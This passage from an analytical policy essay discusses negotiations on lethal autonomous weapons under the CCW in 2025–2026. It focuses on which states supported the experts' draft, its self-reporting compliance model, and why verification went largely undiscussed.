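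In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva experts' draft. They included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye or Ukraine (42 High Contracting Parties, 2025). Most of the states with the most experience of swarms were therefore missing. By March 2026 the number had grown to more than 70, according to Varella (2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

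The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS would have left states to check their own compliance. It required each state to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate the laws of war, and encouraged states to share their weapon review practices voluntarily. The draft didn't specify who should receive the incident reports. Reporting to other governments would come close to the self-reporting on Wan and colleagues' scale, but other governments would learn nothing from reports that went only to the state's own ministry.

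Supporters of a treaty didn't ask for much more. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations and proposed two additional provisions, both about permitted targets rather than verification. Supporters may have feared that a debate about inspectors would give opponents another reason to refuse, though none seems to have said so.

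Opponents of the rules have little need to discuss how to check compliance with them. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to a United Nations transcript. Britain and China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but they did not mention verification in those statements.

The experts could still add verification to the instrument they are now developing, but the November conference was an unpromising start. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that procedural disagreements kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.
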